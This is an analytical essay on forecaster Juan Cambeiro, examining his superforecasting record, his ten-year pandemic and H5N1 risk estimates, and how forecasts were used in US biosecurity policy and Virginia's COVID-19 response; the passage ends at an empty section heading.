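# Juan Cambeiro on superforecasting as a tool for pandemic and catastrophic risk policy

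## Who is Juan Cambeiro, and what is superforecasting?

Juan Cambeiro is a forecaster with a background in biology and epidemiology who became known during the COVID-19 pandemic for the accuracy of his predictions. He has worked as an analyst at Metaculus, a website where many people put probabilities on precisely worded questions, and as a biosecurity fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. He is also a superforecaster, meaning that his record in forecasting tournaments places him among the most accurate participants. The company Good Judgment has awarded him that title.

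### Where the word comes from

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, mostly geopolitical, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran with thousands of online volunteers. According to a review by AI Impacts, a research group that tries to predict the course of AI, the project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, apparently meaning that its error scores were that much lower.

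Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them into teams together for the following year. About 70% of them kept the status from one year to the next, compared with the 2% or so expected from luck alone. So they had real skill, though the 70% figure somewhat overstates it because they also had good teammates, and the project's teams were on average 23% more accurate than people working alone. Volunteers whom the project randomly assigned to an hour-long training course did better in all four years. Of the habits the course taught, only looking for comparable past cases had a significant positive correlation with accuracy.

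### Questions, scores and combined forecasts

A forecasting platform is a website, such as Metaculus or the company's public site Good Judgment Open, where people forecast on such questions and are scored once the outcomes are known. Much of the work of writing a question goes into its resolution criteria, the rules the author sets in advance for deciding the answer. When The Economist and a user called belikewater (2021) asked on Good Judgment Open about a possible successor to the Delta variant of the coronavirus, they named the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) table that would decide the answer and specified that the agency's "Nowcast" estimates would count and that Delta's own sublineages would not.

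Cambeiro has written such questions himself. On 27 November 2021, under the username juancambeiro, he asked Metaculus users *When will Omicron become the predominant SARS-CoV-2 variant in the U.S.?* (2021). The crowd of 208 forecasters predicted 22 December, and the answer was 19 December. In *What will be the total number of monkeypox cases* (2022), he asked about a month ahead for the US count at the end of August. The crowd predicted 19,300, and the answer was 18,989. But the first question stayed open until 14 January, almost four weeks after the event, and the second until the day of the count. If these are the crowd's closing forecasts, much of their accuracy came from late information.

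Good Judgment Open grades forecasters with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities they gave and what happened. The site adds the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so its scores run from 0 to 2, and lower is better. If a forecaster puts 85% on yes and 15% on no, and the answer is yes, the score is (1 − 0.85)² + (0 − 0.15)² = 0.045. If the answer is no, it is (0 − 0.85)² + (1 − 0.15)² = 1.445. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Someone who always answers fifty-fifty gets 0.5, and someone who always says 85% and is right 85% of the time averages about 0.255.

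The headline number on a platform is usually an ensemble, a single forecast that combines many people's or many models' forecasts. Metaculus has traditionally shown a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Good Judgment Project also "extremized" its combined forecasts, pushing them away from 50%, on the reasoning that people who each hold only part of the evidence will each be too cautious. One common way to do this is to raise the odds to a power greater than one. A combined forecast of 70% means odds of 7 to 3; squared, those become 49 to 9, or about 84%. (If everybody has read the same news, of course, this only makes a shared mistake bolder.)

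An ensemble can also combine forecasts from people and computational models. *Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022), which Cambeiro co-authored, did this with predictions of US COVID-19 cases and deaths two or three weeks ahead, collected from two crowds each month from January to June 2021. It called the results promising. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) reported that combined human forecasts often outperformed computational models. Four of its nine authors, including Cambeiro, worked for Metaculus or Good Judgment, which have an interest in the result.

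### Career and public record

Cambeiro earned a degree in biological sciences at Hunter College and worked as a research assistant in a molecular biology lab there and in clinical research at three New York City medical centers. He then began a master's in public health at Columbia University, studying epidemiology and biostatistics. He was at Metaculus by January 2021. At IFP he studied how US policy could make indoor spaces resistant to pathogens, and the institute lists six pieces under his name, from December 2022 to November 2023. Two are articles, one on the odds that the H5N1 bird flu would turn out worse than COVID-19 and one on indoor air. The other four respond to federal agencies' requests for information.

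There is less public information about his work after that. IFP now calls him a former fellow. The latest work found with his name on it is McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues' *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (April 2024), a paper with thirteen authors on forecasts of the 2022 outbreak. Other researchers still cite the joint papers; two are in the references of *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025), which is about using expert knowledge in public health forecasting. There is no public sign of what he has worked on since the mpox paper, or of whether his views have changed.

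He also belongs to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong tournament records. A team of three other members won first place for the group in 2020 and 2021 on the platform CSET-Foretell, later called INFER.

Besides the articles, the IFP filings and the co-authored papers, the public record includes some forum comments and two podcasts from 2021, both with the forecasting site Global Guessing. In the first, released on 8 July, the hosts Clay Graubard and Andrew Eaddy discussed three of his forecasts with him, on mortgage interest rates, US COVID deaths and the Tokyo Olympics. According to the show notes, two had ended up on the right side of 50% and one on the wrong side, and they talked about where the error in that one might have come from. The second podcast, from December, was about Omicron. No transcript of either has turned up, and the show notes list the hosts' topics but not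 his answers, so they don't show what he thinks.

Some of Cambeiro's forum comments may not reflect his current views, so their dates matter. In one, apparently from 2021, he described himself as "by no means a biosecurity expert" and thought that people should not have high hopes for ultraviolet light against future pandemics, since it would work almost only against infection from contaminated surfaces. In December 2022 he answered a request from the Environmental Protection Agency with a filing entitled *Research Into Far-UVC Systems Can Help Us Prevent the Next Pandemic*. Far-UVC is a band of ultraviolet light that researchers are studying as a way to disinfect the air in occupied rooms, so the two positions may not directly conflict. He has also marked several comments from the first months of COVID-19 as ones he no longer endorses, including one saying that there did not yet seem to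 be any local transmission in the United States.

### How good is his record?

Most of the figures come from Samotsvety's member list, which gives his results as of 27 May 2023. He came first in the COVID-19 tournament of FOCUS, a later IARPA program. He also came first in Good Judgment Open's challenge on the 2020 US election and second in its "In the News" challenge that year. In the site's coronavirus challenge, he was first in 2020, second overall by July 2021 and third by May 2023. His rank may have fallen without his forecasts getting worse, because he did not answer every question.

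His overall Brier score on Good Judgment Open was 0.25, 21% below the median of 0.317 (lower is better). A perfectly calibrated person who said 85% every time would earn about the same score. His result is good but not extraordinary among Samotsvety members. Of the twelve for whom the group gives such a comparison, only one has a smaller lead over the median. However, the score covers all his forecasts on the site, and his reputation rests on his COVID-19 forecasts in particular.

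Nuño Sempere (2021), a forecaster on the same list of members, gave the strongest praise in *Forecasting Newsletter*, calling Cambeiro's track record "nigh unbeatable" and recommending "adopting his probabilities as your own, and acting accordingly." About a year later, in an online discussion of Omicron, somebody asked what the praise was based on. A forecaster who had competed against Cambeiro replied that there is no clean way to compare people across platforms and sets of questions, but still thought him plausibly one of the best COVID forecasters, at least among those who publish their forecasts. The forecaster added that intelligence agencies or trading firms might have better ones in private.

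The reply is more convincing. People choose which questions to answer, and some questions are far harder than others. Even within Samotsvety, the median against which each member is compared ranges from 0.246 to 0.372, because each answered a different selection. Dividing a score by its median corrects for only some of this, and it can't put a Good Judgment Open score and a Metaculus score on one scale. Cambeiro has placed high in several separate contests, which is decent evidence of skill at predicting COVID-19. But adopting his numbers wholesale is justified only if his forecast beats the ensemble one could have used instead.

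### The variant forecast of December 2020

Sempere was writing about Cambeiro's forecast for B.1.1.7, the new coronavirus lineage later called Alpha. In December 2020, evidence emerged that it was rapidly displacing older lineages in southeast England. Cambeiro gave an 85% chance that B.1.1.7 was more than 30% more transmissible than those older lineages.

He was very probably right. In *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2…*, Davies, Abbott and colleagues (2021) used several statistical and epidemic models and put the increase at 43 to 90%. Other estimates range more widely, from 29 to 130%, according to *Introduction and transmission of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7, Alpha variant, in Denmark*. Public Health England's estimate was right around his threshold. The agency followed up contacts of known cases and found infections in 12.9% of the contacts of people with the new variant,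 against 9.7% for the old ones. It derived an increase of 25 to 40% from this, as the review *SARS-CoV-2 and Coronavirus Disease Mitigation* reports.

Metaculus had a question very close to his forecast, which may or may not be the one he was answering. *Will a single novel SARS-CoV-2 variant…* (2020), which opened on 27 December, required the variant to spread at least 30% more easily than older ones and to infect ten million people by the middle of 2021. It resolved as yes.

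On 18 December the British government's advisers on new respiratory viruses had already published an estimate of 71%, with a confidence interval from 67 to 75%. A reader who trusted them completely would have gone well above 85%. Cambeiro was in effect judging how likely an early official estimate was to be badly wrong, and 15% was a sensible allowance. The crowd on Metaculus made a similar forecast. Metaculus' *Urgent need for expanded surveillance and forecasting of novel SAR-CoV-2 variants* (2021), an open letter of 8 January with Cambeiro as the first listed signatory, called for more genetic sequencing and for the use of forecasts in policy. It cited the Metaculus consensus, which gave a 90% chance that one of the new variants, from Britain or South Africa, was over 30% more transmissible, and a 74% chance that the increase was over 50%. If both had been answering the same question,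 Cambeiro's 85% would have earned a Brier score of 0.045 and the crowd's 90% a slightly better 0.02. Readers who followed Sempere's advice did well, but they would also have done well by checking the Metaculus forecast.

### From questions lasting weeks to rare disasters

Cambeiro's record comes largely from questions that resolved within weeks or months. Questions in the original tournament ran for more than a month but less than a year, and the organizers picked ones for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%. A severe pandemic, by contrast, has a low probability in any one year, so a year without one provides very little evidence about whose forecast was right.

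Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of some disaster at 1% and another puts it at 3%. The second expects three times as many disasters, which should make a large difference to a government's budget. Twenty years without a disaster would discredit neither forecaster, since the chance of that is 82% on the first forecast and 54% on the second. The Brier score hardly separates them either. If 1% is correct, saying 3% adds an average penalty of 0.0008 per question, while saying 50% when the correct figure is 70% adds 0.08, a hundred times as much. A person could therefore be excellent at judging middling probabilities and poor at judging small ones, and it would take centuries of scores to detect the difference.

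AI Impacts argues in a review that the habits of good forecasters look like general skills for finding the truth, because people who were accurate on some questions in a fairly diverse set tended to be accurate on the others. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. But AI Impacts also notes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to about two years out and much less so at five, ten or twenty. Superforecasters can also be wrong as a group about a fast-moving field. In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, the Forecasting Research Institute's study of how large language models might add to biological risk, superforecasters and subject experts both predicted that certain AI capabilities would not emerge until at least 2030. Tests that the institute ran with the biosecurity group SecureBio indicated that some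 of those capabilities already existed.

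## How does he estimate the chance of the next pandemic?

In two articles from early 2023, Cambeiro explained how he estimates the chance of a pandemic from any new pathogen over ten years and from H5N1 bird flu over one year. In both, he starts from a base rate, which is how often something happened among comparable past cases (the reference class). He then adjusts it for what is different about the present, which forecasters call taking an inside view.

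### A one-in-five chance over ten years

In *What Comes After COVID*, an article for the magazine Asterisk dated 7 March, Cambeiro (2023) asked whether a pandemic from a novel pathogen would begin between 2023 and 2032 and kill more than 20 million people. The question resembles one in a biosecurity tournament he had launched on Metaculus. He counted excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal times, because so many pandemic deaths are never confirmed. For COVID-19, The Economist estimated 20.3 million excess deaths by the end of 2022, compared with 6.7 million confirmed deaths. The deaths also had to occur within about three years, which rules out HIV/AIDS.

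Cambeiro began his reference class in 1900. Data from before then are sparse, the pathogens behind older outbreaks are often uncertain, and the world was less connected. Between 1900 and 2022 he found twelve pandemics, epidemics and outbreaks, of which only the 1918 flu and COVID-19 met his definition. Two in 123 years is about 1.6% a year, or 16% a decade. (He multiplied by ten. Compounding the yearly risk gives 15%, which makes no practical difference.)

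He then makes eight adjustments to the 16% forecast. He lowers it to 13% for better sanitation, hygiene and general health, to 10% for faster detection and the faster vaccines and treatments that follow, to 8.5% for better medical care, and to 7.5% for the possible use of masks and distancing. He then raises it to 12% for accidental laboratory leaks, to 16% for biotechnology that makes it easier to engineer a pathogen deliberately, to 18% for more contact between people and animals, and to 19% for air travel.

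Leaks and easier biotechnology account for 8.5 of the 11.5 points of increase. Without them he would have forecast 9 or 10%, so nearly half of his estimate comes from dangers for which his reference class provides little evidence. He gives reasons for the increases, such as the growing number of high-security laboratories handling dangerous pathogens, but no calculation behind the 4.5 points for leaks or the 4 for engineering. The reductions are also open to question, because much of the improvement since 1918 had already happened when COVID-19, one of the two pandemics in his sample, struck. It killed 20 million people in a world that already had modern hospitals and that produced a vaccine within a year.

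Still, the eight adjustments nearly cancel out, and most of the uncertainty comes from having only two events to count. Cambeiro doesn't give a confidence interval, but the usual 95% interval for two events in 123 years runs from about 2% to 44% a decade. The starting forecast also depends on which events the definition includes. COVID-19 barely qualifies, at 20.3 million deaths. A threshold of 25 million would exclude it and halve the starting forecast to 8%, while a longer time window would include HIV/AIDS and raise it to 24%. Cambeiro chose 20 million because he wanted the probability of something like COVID-19 or worse, but a threshold set just below the death toll of the most recent disaster is certain to include that disaster.

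A month later, the London company Airfinity put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 within ten years at 27.5%. Pringle (2023) reported in *Disease forecasters are convinced there’s a 27% chance of another COVID-like pandemic* that the figure came from 150,000 simulations, which varied factors such as a pathogen's infectiousness and fatality rate. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, also used simulations and found a 50% chance of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 within 25 years, or about 24% per decade if the risk is constant.

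The think tank modeled only naturally arising diseases, so its estimate should be compared with the 9 or 10% that remains of Cambeiro's 19% without laboratory leaks and engineered pathogens. That is less than half the think tank's figure. Airfinity also gave vaccines far more weight than Cambeiro did. It estimated that having effective ones ready within 100 days would cut the risk from 27.5% to 8.1%, whereas he lowered his estimate only from 13% to 10% to account for detection, vaccines and treatments together. The two estimates are compatible because Airfinity assumed that the world would meet the 100-day target, while Cambeiro was guessing how fast it would really be. In the United States, the first COVID-19 vaccine was authorized 326 days after the first confirmed case.

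### Which kind of pathogen?

Cambeiro used all twelve events to estimate what would cause such a pandemic. These include what he "somewhat subjectively" called near-pandemics, meaning potentially very lethal new pathogens that spread a little between people and then died out. The near-pandemics cluster in recent decades, which he thought was probably because nobody recorded the smaller outbreaks of the early 20th century.

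Influenza viruses caused five of the twelve, coronaviruses three, other known viruses three and cholera one. He first gave more weight to influenza and coronaviruses, since each had caused one of the two big pandemics. Then he moved some of that weight back, partly because 11 of the 26 virus families that infect humans have no prototype vaccine. He ended with 47.2% for influenza, 20.8% for coronaviruses, 23% for other known viruses and 9% for everything else. The decimals come from the arithmetic, in which he undid a third of his earlier increase for influenza. In the text he rounds influenza to one in two.

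A split like this can help a government decide which prototype vaccines to fund. Cambeiro declined to be more specific than virus families, to avoid spreading information that could help someone cause harm. That is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders can't check any more detailed judgments he may have made.

### H5N1 in eight steps

Three weeks before the Asterisk article, Cambeiro applied the same approach to a single virus in IFP's *What Are the Odds H5N1 Is Worse Than COVID-19?* (2023). H5N1 had infected hundreds of millions of birds since 2021, and in October 2022 it had probably spread between mink on a Spanish farm. He thought it reasonable that many experts hesitate to put probabilities on what such a virus will do next, but argued that governments need at least rough guesses to decide how worried to be.

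He started with two base rates. There had been five flu pandemics in 122 years, or about 4% a year, and only one of them, in 1918, was as deadly as COVID-19, which gives 0.8% a year. But none of the five was H5N1. For events that have never happened, forecasters often use Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). The modern H5N1 strain was discovered in 1996 and had caused no pandemic in the 27 years since, so the rule gives a chance of 1/29, or 3.4%, for the next year.

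The rule depends heavily on where the count begins. In *H5N1*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten from about the start of 2025, Scott Alexander dates the first detection of the virus to a flock of Scottish chickens in 1959. Counting from then gives a yearly chance of 1/66, or 1.5%. The rule also gives 3.4% to any other animal virus that has gone the same 27 years without causing a pandemic, so ten such viruses would together cause one about every three years. Cambeiro called both of his methods very rough and concluded only that a flu pandemic of some kind has a yearly chance of a few percent, and one caused by H5N1 probably at least 1%.

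He made his actual forecast by decomposition, splitting the path to a pandemic into steps, estimating the probability of each step if the earlier ones had happened, and multiplying those probabilities. The last column below shows the product up to each step.

| Step | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| H5N1 really has spread between non-human mammals | 95% | 95% |
| The spread among them is sustained, or soon will be | 90% | 86% |
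| Genetic changes arise that help it spread through the air | 85% | 73% |
| The changed virus can spread between people at least somewhat | 40% | 29% |
| Each infected person infects more than one other on average | 20% | 5.8% |
| Containment fails and it spreads around the world | 90% | 5.2% |
| It causes at least 10,000 confirmed deaths | 95% | 5.0% |
| It becomes as bad as COVID-19 or worse | 80% | 4.0% |

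Cambeiro wrote that there were not enough reliable data to build reference classes for these steps, so they are "the author's best guesses given his forecasting experience." Writing them down lets a reader who disagrees see exactly where, but the errors multiply. Halving the 20% step halves the result, to 2%, and lowering all eight numbers by a tenth gives 1.7%. The two steps about spread between people have the least evidence behind them. Setting them to 20% and 10% would give a final forecast of 1%, while 60% and 30% would give 9%.

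However, his estimate of severity is the most doubtful part of the forecast. His last three steps multiply to 68%, so he thought an H5N1 strain able to keep spreading between people would more likely than not become as bad as COVID-19. Only one of the five flu pandemics since 1900 was that bad. If H5N1 had the same one-in-five chance, the forecast would fall from 4% to 1.2%.

Cambeiro's reason for expecting worse was that H5N1 is unusually lethal. He rejected the World Health Organization's (WHO) 56% fatality rate as a large overestimate, since mild cases mostly go uncounted, but thought that the true rate would probably exceed 10%. Alexander found this unlikely and judged the 4% too high. He gave a 5% chance of any H5N1 pandemic in the next year and a 7% chance that it would be at least as severe as the 1918 flu, which makes 0.35% for both. That is less than a tenth of Cambeiro's figure,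 and almost all of the gap comes from severity. On whether H5N1 would become able to cause a pandemic at all, they were close, at 5.8% and 5%. (Alexander's bar was also higher, at about 50 million deaths.)

Newer evidence leaves the question open. CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) reports three deaths among 75 confirmed American cases since 2024, or 4%. A preprint that Avian Flu Diary (2026) covered in April estimated that H5N1 kills 15.3% of the people it infects, with an interval from 0.5% to 64.2%. Cambeiro noted that a strain adapted to people might be milder if it infected the upper airway instead of the lungs.

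Alexander also argued more generally against reacting strongly to a visible threat. The base rate for flu pandemics already averages over years in which an alarming strain was circulating and years in which none was. Learning of an alarming strain should therefore raise the estimate, but by less than it feels like it should. Alexander raised his own only from 5% to 7.5% for all flu strains together. Cambeiro's rose fivefold, from 0.8% for a flu pandemic as bad as COVID-19 to 4% for one caused by H5N1 alone.

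### From a probability to a budget

Cambeiro used the 4% estimate to argue for spending. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, so a 4% chance of a similarly costly pandemic has an expected cost of $640 billion. He considered this figure conservative because an H5N1 pandemic would probably be deadlier and because he had counted only one year of risk.

He recommended five things to the federal government:

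- Expand testing and genetic sequencing of H5N1, especially in Asia and Africa.
- Ban mink farms or buy them out, since human and bird flu viruses can combine in mink.
- Do no gain-of-function research on H5N1, meaning experiments that would make it spread more easily between mammals. He thought that they would teach us little of practical use, and that the virus could escape.
- Lay the groundwork for mass-producing a vaccine, and vaccinate as many birds as possible.
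- Spend more on preventing pandemics in general.

The $640 billion is the value of removing the risk completely, which no program can do. Cutting the risk from 4% to 3% would be worth $160 billion. Cambeiro doesn't estimate how much any of his five measures would lower the risk, which is the number a budget office would need most.

Whether the risk is 4% or 0.35% hardly matters for mink farms. The industry's own figure for American pelts was $80 million, so closing the farms pays off if it lowers the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by one in 200,000, a tiny share of either estimate. The forecast matters much more for bigger programs. Cambeiro compared the $640 billion with the $81.7 billion over five years that President Biden had requested for pandemic preparedness. To break even, that spending would have to lower the chance of a COVID-scale pandemic by about half a percentage point. At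 19% a decade, the five-year chance is about 10%, so the program would need to remove a twentieth of it, which seems achievable. If H5N1 in a single year were the only concern and Alexander's figure were right, the whole risk would be less than half a point and the spending could not pay for itself.

### Do the two forecasts fit together?

A 19% chance over ten years works out to about 2% a year for all pathogens, but Cambeiro gave H5N1 alone a 4% chance in one year of causing nearly the same death toll. Both estimates can be right if that year was unusually dangerous, and Cambeiro thought it was. The outbreak in birds was the largest ever for H5N1, and he expected the risk to fall if outbreaks returned to normal. If the first year carried a 4% risk, the 19% total leaves a little under 2% a year for the other nine.

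The two estimates are harder to reconcile on influenza. He assigned 47% of the 19% to flu viruses, which is 9% for the decade. If H5N1 accounts for 4 percentage points of that in the first year, only about 0.6% a year remains for all flu strains after that. This is less than the 0.8% he had calculated from history, and he had also written that the later risk from H5N1 would be "still uncomfortably high." So either the 4% was too high or the ten-year figure was too low. The 4% is more likely to be wrong because so much of it depends on severity.

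### What has happened since

His forecast covered the year to February 2024, and no H5N1 pandemic began in that time. By early 2025 the virus had spread widely in American dairy cattle, and some other forecasters were giving probabilities similar to his, but for 10,000 cases, a far lower threshold than 20 million deaths. Alexander reported that Metaculus gave a 5% chance of 10,000 human cases in the United States during 2025, while the prediction market Manifold gave 40%. A panel of forecasters in the article *Bird Flu* gave a 4.5% chance of 10,000 confirmed cases of human-to-human spread that year. If that many cases did occur, the panel expected 910,000 deaths on average, so it was much less pessimistic than Cambeiro.

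Metaculus' *Human Transmission of H5N1 Before 2026?* and the question about 10,000 American cases both resolved as no. In Good Judgment Open's *Will the World Health Organization (WHO) declare a Public Health Emergency* (2025), the crowd's final forecast was a 7% chance of an international emergency over H5N1 before 2026, and that question also resolved as no.

In late May 2026, the Center for Health Security (2026) reported that the United States had gone six months without a confirmed human case of H5N1. Cases resumed in October. Washington and Oregon reported five in two months, bringing the US total since April 2024 to 76, according to the European disease agency's 1 December update, reproduced in Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026). At least four of the five people worked on dairy farms. One died, and WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) describes this as the first reported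 death linked to infected dairy cattle. Investigators found no new cases among the patients' close contacts, and both WHO and the CDC still rate the risk to the general public as low. In *H5N1 avian influenza case reported in China, in man entering from Vietnam*, Herriman (2026) reported 1,005 human cases worldwide since 2003.

The virologist Angela Rasmussen is more worried. In *How to Cause a Bird Flu Pandemic*, Rasmussen (2026) wrote on 30 November that nobody can predict whether H5N1 will adapt to people, but that the risk of a pandemic "has never been higher." In a post on 4 December she cited reports of uncounted cases among farm workers in Washington. Her warning may well be compatible with the agencies' rating of "low", since a risk can be higher than ever and still be small. Neither is enough for a government to decide how much to spend, which is why Cambeiro wanted a number.

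Because pandemics are rare, one year without one is almost no evidence about whether his forecast was accurate. A reader who began by giving his 4% and Alexander's 0.35% equal credence should still give the 4% forecast 49% credence after such a year. A year without a pandemic is much stronger evidence against Manifold's forecast, because 40% is so high.

The intermediate steps are easier to check, and Cambeiro was right about sustained spread among mammals. The UN's food and health agencies and the World Organisation for Animal Health jointly counted 1,088 infected American dairy herds and at least four separate introductions from other animals (FAO/WHO/WOAH, 2026), so most of the herds must have caught the virus from other cattle. But treating those two steps as certain and keeping his other numbers raises the forecast only from 4% to 4.7%, because he had already assumed they were likely.

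He looks too confident about what would follow. His chain implies a 73% chance that changes helping the virus spread through the air had occurred or soon would, and a 29% chance of a strain at least somewhat transmissible between people. As of May 2026, the joint assessment still described the viruses as adapted to birds and needing further genetic changes to spread efficiently between people, and experiments had generally not shown efficient spread through respiratory droplets. The 29% is harder to score because he didn't say what would count as "somewhat" transmissible. A forecaster quoted in Alexander's post counted six probable cases of human-to-human spread of bird flu up to 2007, none of them sustained. If those cases count, H5N1 was already "somewhat" transmissible long before he wrote.

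## How would he have governments use forecasts, and what happened when one did?

In his H5N1 article, Cambeiro gave the government a probability and a list of things to spend money on. *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk*, a comment from the Institute for Progress (IFP), describes how an agency could produce such probabilities itself. IFP filed it on 9 June 2023 with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the US military and had asked for advice on the ethical, legal and societal effects of new technologies. The comment has no byline, but IFP lists it under both Cambeiro and Arielle D'Souza, a fellow who works on federal biosecurity policy, so the recommendations may not be his alone.

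### Advice to DARPA

As technology gets cheaper to develop, hostile governments and small groups can more easily misuse what DARPA invents. IFP therefore suggested two steps for assessing proposed programs. DARPA would first consult a wide range of people about what could go wrong. For the dangers they identified, it would then estimate the probability that an adversary would misuse, steal or copy the technology within a set period, and how much damage that would do.

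The estimates would help DARPA decide whether to go ahead with a program and in what order to develop technologies. If a tool for engineering pathogens and a way to detect engineered pathogens both look feasible, for example, it is better to have the detector first.

IFP suggested three groups that could do the forecasting. A dedicated in-house team could forecast continuously and follow wider trends in technology. DARPA's Tech Council, an existing body of experts, could make forecasts as part of its oversight. Or program managers, who know their projects best, could make their own forecasts, though IFP warned that they "may face pressure to downplay the risks of the projects they champion."

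Scoring managers' forecasts would do little to remove that pressure. The Brier score barely penalizes a manager who says 1% when the true chance of misuse is 5%, and one person runs too few programs for the difference to show. For this reason, an in-house team looks like the best choice, although its members would also work for an agency that wants its programs to succeed. IFP also wanted security experts and red teams, who look for weaknesses in a plan, to review the forecasts and the reasoning behind them.

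IFP thought most of the questions should be small ones that resolve while the forecasters are still in their jobs. DARPA could then measure the forecasters' accuracy, improve its methods, and consider the results when judging estimates of more distant and more serious risks. IFP also pointed to the Good Judgment Project's one-hour training course, which improved accuracy by about 14% over a year.

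Starting with short-term questions is a good way to weed out bad forecasters, since people who do badly on two-year questions deserve little trust on twenty-year ones. Doing well on two-year questions is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters. DARPA could partly address this by asking about early steps toward a disaster, such as whether an outside laboratory will reproduce a technique within two years.

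### The Biosecurity Tournament

The tournament that Cambeiro launched a year earlier also combined short and long questions. Metaculus' *Biosecurity Tournament* (2022) opened on 9 June 2022 in partnership with IFP and Guarding Against Pandemics, a nonprofit that paid for $25,000 in prizes. It aimed to map future biological risks, help direct money to the measures that would do the most good, and guide where people put their attention and effort. It focused on global catastrophic biological risks, meaning biological disasters too large for governments and the private sector to control.

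One of the first questions Metaculus announced was whether a novel pathogen would kill more than 25 million people between 2022 and 2031. Another was when a handheld genetic sequencer would cost less than $250. Metaculus set aside $15,000 in prizes for questions in a two-year phase and $10,000 for questions that will not resolve until 2032. Forecasting on the long-term questions closed in December 2024, so the winners will wait about eight years for a share of a fairly small prize.

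Metaculus also considered using conditional questions in a second round. Forecasters would estimate how likely an outcome is if, for example, the government funds a particular measure, and how likely it is if the government doesn't. The difference between the two probabilities is an estimate of how much the measure would help, which is missing from Cambeiro's H5N1 article.

The plan was to share the forecasts with public health experts and inform their decisions, but there is no documented case of an official acting on one.

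### The Omicron trial in Virginia

Virginia is a better test, because its health department helped choose the questions and most of the answers came within weeks. Cambeiro helped organize the department's partnership with Metaculus, which began in April 2021. *Utility of human judgment ensembles during times of pandemic uncertainty* (Venkatramanan, Cambeiro and colleagues, October 2022) reports on the part of the partnership that covered the first Omicron wave.

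From November 2021 to March 2022, 129 people made 8,355 predictions on 60 questions in six three-week rounds. The questions covered cases, hospital patients and vaccinations in Virginia, and when cases would peak and bottom out. About 25 to 30 people answered each question. Metaculus hid the crowd's forecast for the first three-sevenths of the time a question was open, to encourage independent thinking. The ensemble forecast gave extra weight to people with good track records.

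The case forecasts were about as accurate as the CDC's national ensemble of computational models up to four weeks ahead. That is impressive for a few dozen volunteers, but they could look up the public model forecasts before making their own, and might have done worse without them. Venkatramanan and colleagues acknowledge that such forecasters rely on public data, models and new scientific papers.

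Most vaccine forecasts were within one percentage point of the outcome by the time the questions closed, though some had started as much as ten points off. They were usually more accurate than a straight line drawn through the last few days of data, at least for the longer-range questions. This was a fairly easy test, since the share of people vaccinated changes slowly and can't go down.

The forecasters did much worse as Omicron took off. In the second round, their case forecasts for four and eight weeks ahead rose quickly but only kept pace with the latest count instead of projecting the growth forward. This was partly because each question had an upper bound on what people could enter, and some forecasts bunched up against it. But the forecasters were also too cautious. In the third round, the ensemble stayed noticeably below the upper bound until the last few days, while the actual number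 of cases passed it. The national models also underestimated the surge. Once cases were falling, the forecasters expected too many.

The forecasters came within about a week of the Omicron peak, on 13 January. However, they had already settled on mid-January in the first round, when they knew little about Omicron, and Venkatramanan and colleagues think the forecasters were mostly going by the previous winter. In the last round, they expected cases to keep falling, so they predicted the highest count at the start of the twelve-week window. New Omicron sublineages then caused another wave, and the highest count came at the end of the window, on 20 May. The 84-day error was the largest the question allowed.

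A forecast that mostly follows the latest count will look accurate on average, because the count changes little in most weeks. But a health department most needs a forecast just before a surge, when it still has time to find beds and staff.

The summer before, the crowd had missed the Delta wave in the same way. Keep Virginia Safe, a larger tournament in the same partnership, included the question *In Virginia, what will be the 7-day moving average* (Metaculus-Partners and juancambeiro, 2021), which asked how many new cases a day the state would have on 1 August. The crowd predicted 194, and the answer was 1,245. The question closed on 1 July. By mid-June, modelers at the University of Virginia had projected a late-summer wave in one of their scenarios, based on what Delta had done in India. They didn't say how likely that scenario was, so it wasn't exactly a prediction, but it gave officials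 a reason to plan for a wave.

That question was unusual for the tournament. When Metaculus reported on the tournament in July 2022, 30 numerical questions had resolved. The crowd's final forecast was within 10% of the answer on 19 of them and within 50% on 27.

### Catching an official mistake

On 20 December 2021, the CDC estimated that Omicron had caused 73.2% of US cases in the week of 12 to 18 December. Many forecasters on Metaculus called this implausible given how fast Omicron was growing. The CDC later revised the estimate to 22.5%, below its original 95% interval of 34% to 94.9%.

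The forecasters could check the CDC's estimate because the ratio of new-variant to old-variant cases multiplies by about the same factor each day. A share of 22.5% means a ratio of 0.29 to 1, while 73.2% means 2.7 to 1, more than nine times higher. The crowd's final estimate of Omicron's growth advantage over Delta was 30%. If that is a daily rate, Omicron needed eight or nine days to get from the lower share to the higher one, so the CDC's estimate was more than a week ahead of Omicron's actual spread.

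It was a useful catch, because a department that believed the first estimate would have misjudged how much of the surge was still to come. But Venkatramanan and colleagues chose this example after the fact, and they don't report how often forecasters objected to official estimates that turned out to be right. The forecasters were also far off at first, expecting Omicron to become dominant in mid-March, and they moved to December only as evidence came in. If this was the question that Cambeiro wrote in November, its nearly perfect closing forecast doesn't reflect that early error of almost three months.

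The crowd did better at forecasting how deadly Omicron was. By 6 December it consistently gave more than a 50% chance that the variant was less lethal than Delta. It raised that probability from 67% to 80% between 21 and 23 December, after two new papers found a lower risk of hospitalization.

### Two more tests of accuracy

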